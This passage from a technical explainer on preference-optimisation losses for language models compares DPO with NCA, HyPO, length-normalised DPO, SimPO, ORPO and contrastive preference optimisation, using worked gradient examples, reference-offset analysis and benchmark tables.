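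NCA outperformed DPO most clearly on reasoning. On UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for mathematics, coding and logic, DPO lowered the larger Mixtral 8×7B model's average score over eight benchmarks from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average from 24.5 to 25.5 and NCA raised it to 35.7. As expected from the gradients, the chosen responses became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. Chen and colleagues think this difference matters most where few responses are correct, and recommend DPO for more open-ended tasks. They did not compare NCA on these problems with DPO plus a cross-entropy term, a simpler method that also pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response.

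## What the reference model contributes, and losses that drop it

The reference model enters the DPO loss as one fixed number for each pair. Let d be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and let d_ref be the same difference under the reference model. The log-ratio margin is h = d − d_ref, so the loss on a pair is

−log σ(β(d − d_ref))

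The reference offset, d_ref, stays constant during training and affects the gradient only through its weight, β σ(−β(d − d_ref)). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* that this weight acts mainly as a regulariser, reducing the influence of pairs that the policy has already learned. Some newer losses change the offset, while others set it to zero and so need no reference model.

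### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

As an earlier example showed, the policy can still favour the rejected response after a pair has lost much of its weight. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the exact condition for a correct ranking. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, so that c = −d_ref, the policy makes the chosen response at least as likely as the rejected one exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). For β = 0.1, this gives:

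| Reference model favours | Loss at which the policy's ranking changes | σ(−m) at that point |
|---|---|---|
| the chosen response by 20 nats | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| neither | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| the rejected response by 5 nats | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| the rejected response by 20 nats | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| the rejected response by 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In the fourth row, the loss can fall from 0.69 almost to 0.13 while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. At β = 0.01 the policy must still move 20 nats to rank the pair correctly, but it gets there at a loss of 0.60, when σ(−m) is 0.45. This may be why lowering β in the earlier experiment raised the share of pairs whose probabilities the Mistral model ranked correctly from 50% to 70%.

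Chen and colleagues call this share the ranking accuracy. In 2024 they measured it for four 7-billion-parameter chat models, two trained with DPO and two released by Google and Meta. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, it was 40% to 42% with whole-response probabilities and 53% or 54% with per-token averages. Using the formula for the optimal policy, they also calculated that perfect training at a typical β would give a whole-response accuracy of 93% to 99%. This ideal is probably too high, because the calculation treats the share of raters who preferred a response as the true preference, and a few raters can agree by chance.

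They then trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked how it ranked the training pairs. When validation loss reached its minimum, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. Most of the reduction in loss came from wider margins on pairs already in the right order. These models are old, but the condition on the loss holds for any model.

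A low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, since the RLHF optimum also ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model gives the rejected response a sufficiently higher probability than the chosen one. The policy may also be very unlikely to generate either response. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and point out that a model could rank pairs well and still generate poor text.

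Their experiments support this caution. In one set of runs, they multiplied the offset by a factor between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights stayed near their starting point, but when the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

### Clipping the offset

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, nevertheless regard the early loss of weight on wrongly ranked pairs as a defect, which they call premature satisfaction. Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces a negative offset with zero:

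−log σ(β(d − max(0, d_ref)))

If the reference model ranks a pair correctly, HyPO is identical to DPO. Otherwise, the weight depends only on the policy's own margin. For example, if β = 1, d_ref = −3 and d = −1, the weight σ(−m) is 0.12 in DPO, because the policy has improved on the reference model by 2 nats, and 0.73 in HyPO, because the policy still favours the wrong response. (HyPO is also the abbreviation for hybrid preference optimisation, an older method that adds an online KL penalty to DPO.)

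The change affects many pairs. On UltraFeedback, about 45% had a negative offset even when Yuan and colleagues used a reference model already trained with SimPO, a loss designed to rank responses by probability. In a Llama 3 8B test that changed only the offset, HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4% and won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO.

The headline results also depend on a better reference model and an additional margin of 10 nats. The full method beat DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over length-controlled and raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates for two Llama models. Without the two additions, the advantage was 4.7 points, so clipping accounts for about half of the 8.9-point gain.

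Unlike DPO, HyPO does not have the same optimum as RLHF. Suppose judges are evenly divided over a pair for which the reference model favours one response by 3 nats. DPO keeps the policy's margin at 3 nats, since the labels favour neither response. HyPO sets the reference offset to zero for labels that contradict the reference model but keeps it for labels that agree, so the gradients from the two kinds of label cancel when the policy favours the response by only 1.5 nats. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that HyPO trains strongly on a wrong label when the reference model is right.

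### Response length

Many negative offsets reflect response length rather than quality. Suppose a chosen response has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and the model gives each token a log-probability of −0.8 on average. The totals are −240 and −80, so the shorter response scores 160 nats higher. Chen and colleagues mention earlier evidence that chosen responses are usually longer, which helps explain how whole-response accuracy can fall below 50%.

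DPO's offset subtracts this initial difference. Without an offset, a loss on summed log-probabilities would start with a margin of −160 and push hard to make the long response more likely than the short one. HyPO brings this length effect back for the pairs it clips. On Mistral 7B Instruct, HyPO's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 9 points above its length-controlled rate, which suggests that its responses were long. But the effect isn't consistent, since the raw rate was below the length-controlled rate in the other three main settings.

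DPO doesn't remove the influence of length completely. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both responses, the log-ratios become 6 and 2. The margin grows by 4 nats although the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response:

−log σ(β [s_w/|y_w| − s_l/|y_l|])

Here s_w and s_l are the log-ratios and |y| is a response's length. In the example, both averages are 0.02, so they cancel. *Limite 1B* uses this loss because a summed margin partly reflects length. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* uses it for a similar reason: without it, the policy could learn the paper's 447 pairs about style from length alone.

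Normalisation also changes the optimum. Under ordinary DPO, the optimal log-ratio is (r − β log Z)/β, regardless of response length. Under the normalised loss, it is |y|(r − c)/β, where c is a constant for each prompt. The loss no longer counts length as reward, but the policy moves further from the reference on long responses. If r − c is 0.05 and β = 5, the optimal log-ratio is 1 nat for a response of 100 tokens and 4 nats for one of 400.

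Dividing by length calls for a much larger β, as with Apertus 1.5. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared preference datasets on eight models and used β = 5 for most of them. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the same value with an OLMo 2 model, but kept the ordinary summed loss for a Llama model.

The evidence for normalising DPO is mixed. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), win rates on the first version of AlpacaEval were slightly lower with the normalised loss than with ordinary DPO: 93.0% against 94.7% for Mistral, 91.3% against 91.7% for Llama 3.1 and 78.4% against 79.6% for OLMo. That benchmark doesn't correct for length, so shorter responses could explain the difference. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports clearly lower scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard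 after adding normalisation to its own method. It notes that normalisation also lowers the effective β, so normalisation itself may not be the cause.

Another option, R-DPO, keeps the summed log-ratios and adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the scaled margin, which lowers the weight of pairs whose chosen response is longer. In a 2024 comparison on four models, its length-controlled win rates were within about 2.5 points of DPO's.

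### SimPO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) normalises for length and drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that a model generates text from its own probabilities, so training should use them too. They found that among the training pairs to which DPO gave the correct implicit-reward ranking, almost half had the wrong ranking by average log-probability. If a = log π(y|x)/|y| is this average, the SimPO loss is

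−log σ(m), with m = β(a_w − a_l) − γ

The target margin γ is a positive constant. Gradient descent raises the chosen response's log-probability with weight (β/|y_w|) σ(−m) and lowers the rejected response's with weight (β/|y_l|) σ(−m). If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, each rejected token therefore gets three times the weight of a chosen one.

Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, σ(−m) is 0.5 when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's, making its typical token about 1.65 times as probable. The push continues beyond this point, unlike the push in IPO, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes it as persisting until then. SimPO also weights pairs unequally from the first update. At these settings, σ(−m) is 0.88 for a pair that the starting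 model ranks wrongly by 0.5 per token and 0.12 for one that it ranks correctly by 1.5. DPO would give both 0.5.

Length normalisation matters much more here than in DPO. With Mistral 7B as the base model, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, which fell to 16.8% with γ = 0 and to 11.9% without normalisation. DPO's was 15.1%. The model trained without normalisation wrote long, repetitive text, and the correlation between the average log-probability of a response and its length was 0.82, compared with 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO. DPO's correlation is between the other two because its offset partly corrects for length.

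Increasing γ kept improving ranking accuracy, but beyond a certain point the win rate fell and the chosen responses became less likely. Higher ranking accuracy didn't always lead to better text, as in the experiments that scaled the offset.

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less time to run and used about 10% less memory than a DPO implementation that didn't compute the reference log-probabilities in advance.

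Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive a loss of this kind by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

max_π E_{y∼π} [r(x, y)] + α H(π)

The rest follows the DPO derivation with a uniform reference model, so the implicit reward is α log π(y|x). In the earlier three-response example at α = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, instead of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 with the example's original reference model. The derivation does not produce the division by length or γ, and Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical additions.

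They suggest that γ is a fixed substitute for the margin the reference model supplies in DPO, and show that batch averages of the offset stayed within a narrow range for Pythia 1B. The comparison is loose because they describe the offset as typically negative, which lowers the margin the policy needs, whereas γ raises it. Batch averages also hide differences between pairs, and these differences were large in the earlier study of constrained preference optimisation.

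Nothing in the SimPO loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed fairly small anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. They accept that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. Hu and colleagues go further and claim that developers can never safely train SimPO to convergence.

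### ORPO and contrastive preference optimisation

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines cross-entropy and preference training in one stage. Let p = exp(a) be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The odds are p/(1 − p), and the loss, as *RainbowPO* (2024) and the SimPO paper describe it, is

−log p_w − λ log σ(log (p_w/(1 − p_w)) − log (p_l/(1 − p_l)))

*ORPO* (2024) writes the gradient of the odds term as a difference between two gradients, multiplied by the rejected response's share of the combined odds, δ = odds_l/(odds_w + odds_l). With the cross-entropy gradient added, training pushes log p_w up with weight 1 + λδ/(1 − p_w) and log p_l down with weight λδ/(1 − p_l).

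Suppose the policy ranks a pair wrongly, giving the preferred response p_w = 0.5 and the rejected one p_l = 0.6. The odds are 1 and 1.5, so the weight δ in ORPO's gradient is 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.6. At λ = 0.1, the loss pushes log p_w up with strength 1.12 and log p_l down with strength 0.15, which is close to ordinary cross-entropy training on the preferred response. At λ = 1, the strengths are 2.2 and 1.5.

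The factor 1/(1 − p) in ORPO's gradient grows as a response becomes more likely, from 1.1 at p = 0.1 to 10 at p = 0.9. The ORPO paper describes the reverse, saying that the factor amplifies the gradient when a response is unlikely. Averaging over tokens is also essential to the method, because the probability of a whole response is normally so close to zero that it almost equals the odds.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed a simpler loss for machine translation. It sets DPO's offset to zero, keeps the summed log-probabilities and adds cross-entropy on the chosen response:

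−log σ(βd) − λ log π(y_w|x)

The loss pushes the chosen response up with weight β σ(−βd) + λ and the rejected one down with weight β σ(−βd). *InPars+* (2025) explains that the method replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution. It compares translations from a human, a stronger model and the model being trained, which can therefore also learn to reject errors in the human translation.

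Translations of the same sentence usually have similar lengths, so summing the log-probabilities probably does little harm in translation. In general chat, Meng and colleagues found that contrastive preference optimisation produced responses about 50% longer than SimPO's. On Mistral 7B Instruct, it beat SimPO by 22.6% to 21.0% on Arena-Hard, which doesn't penalise length, but lost by 23.8% to 32.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control.

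The abbreviation CPO can mean either this method or constrained preference optimisation, which does use a reference model. The abbreviation also causes citation errors. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) lists CPO among recent variants of DPO but cites a 2017 paper for it, which predates DPO by six years. In that paper's tests on generating product reviews, CPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO.

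### Comparisons with and without a reference model

SimPO has led DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in two separate sets of experiments, but the scores of both methods depend heavily on the set-up. The table gives length-controlled win rates from the SimPO paper and from the later HyPO paper:

| Starting model | DPO, 2024 | SimPO, 2024 | DPO, 2026 | SimPO, 2026 | HyPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 15.1 | 21.5 | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
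| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18.2 | 22.0 | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

In the first two rows, both teams used the same base models and datasets, yet DPO scored higher in 2026 than SimPO had in 2024. Beating a published DPO score is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better, unless the same team tuned both methods.

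Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses the same way, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They first split ORPO into two stages, SFT and then training on the odds term alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. When they kept the cross-entropy term in the second stage, the win rate was 13.4%. Adding cross-entropy can protect the chosen response's likelihood, but here it seems to have held back preference learning.

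They then compared all eight losses, adding a β to the odds-based ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena-Hard win rates, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, were:

| Loss | Reference model | Compares the two responses directly | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | no | yes | 21.5 |
| ORPO, odds term only | no | yes | 20.9 |
| IPO | yes | yes | 19.1 |
| DPO | yes | yes | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | yes | no | 17.3 |
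| Cal-DPO | yes | no | 15.2 |
| NCA | yes | no | 15.1 |
| ASFT, odds term only | no | no | 13.5 |

APO-Zero and ASFT raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's in separate terms of the loss. Whether a loss compared the two responses directly mattered more than whether it used a reference model. The same pattern held for Mistral 7B, but results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were mixed. On TL;DR summaries, nearly every method won more than 90% of comparisons.

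Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that losses with separate terms use part of the model's capacity to shift all scores for a prompt up or down. On mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models, losses that compare responses directly did as well as those with separate terms, or better. NCA, however, had clearly beaten DPO on reasoning in the paper that introduced it. Differences in tuning may explain some of that earlier advantage.

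*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 DPO variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. None did significantly better than ordinary DPO, which averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The paper estimates that the choice of loss changes results by about 1 point, compared with about 10 for the type of training and 50 for model size. But because the significance test was strict and results varied this much between runs, a variant would have needed an advantage of roughly 6 points to pass, so the study could have missed smaller real improvements.

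A reference model may matter more when the starting policy has had little SFT. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 1% to 5% of the SFT data, DPO and IPO did better than most of the other losses, including SimPO. With 10% of the data, all the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data performance.

The clearest case for a reference model comes from online training. Çağatan and Akgün used reinforcement learning to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with either a KL penalty or a length-normalised entropy bonus. At 2.8 billion parameters, every run with the entropy bonus ended below the SFT model, even at low learning rates, while the KL version stayed stable at a rate ten times higher. The 1-billion-parameter model improved with the bonus at a low rate, but about as much without it. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus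 rewards the policy for any response that has become less likely. These were single runs on small, old models, and SimPO trains on a fixed dataset, which avoids the problem of drifting into newly generated text.
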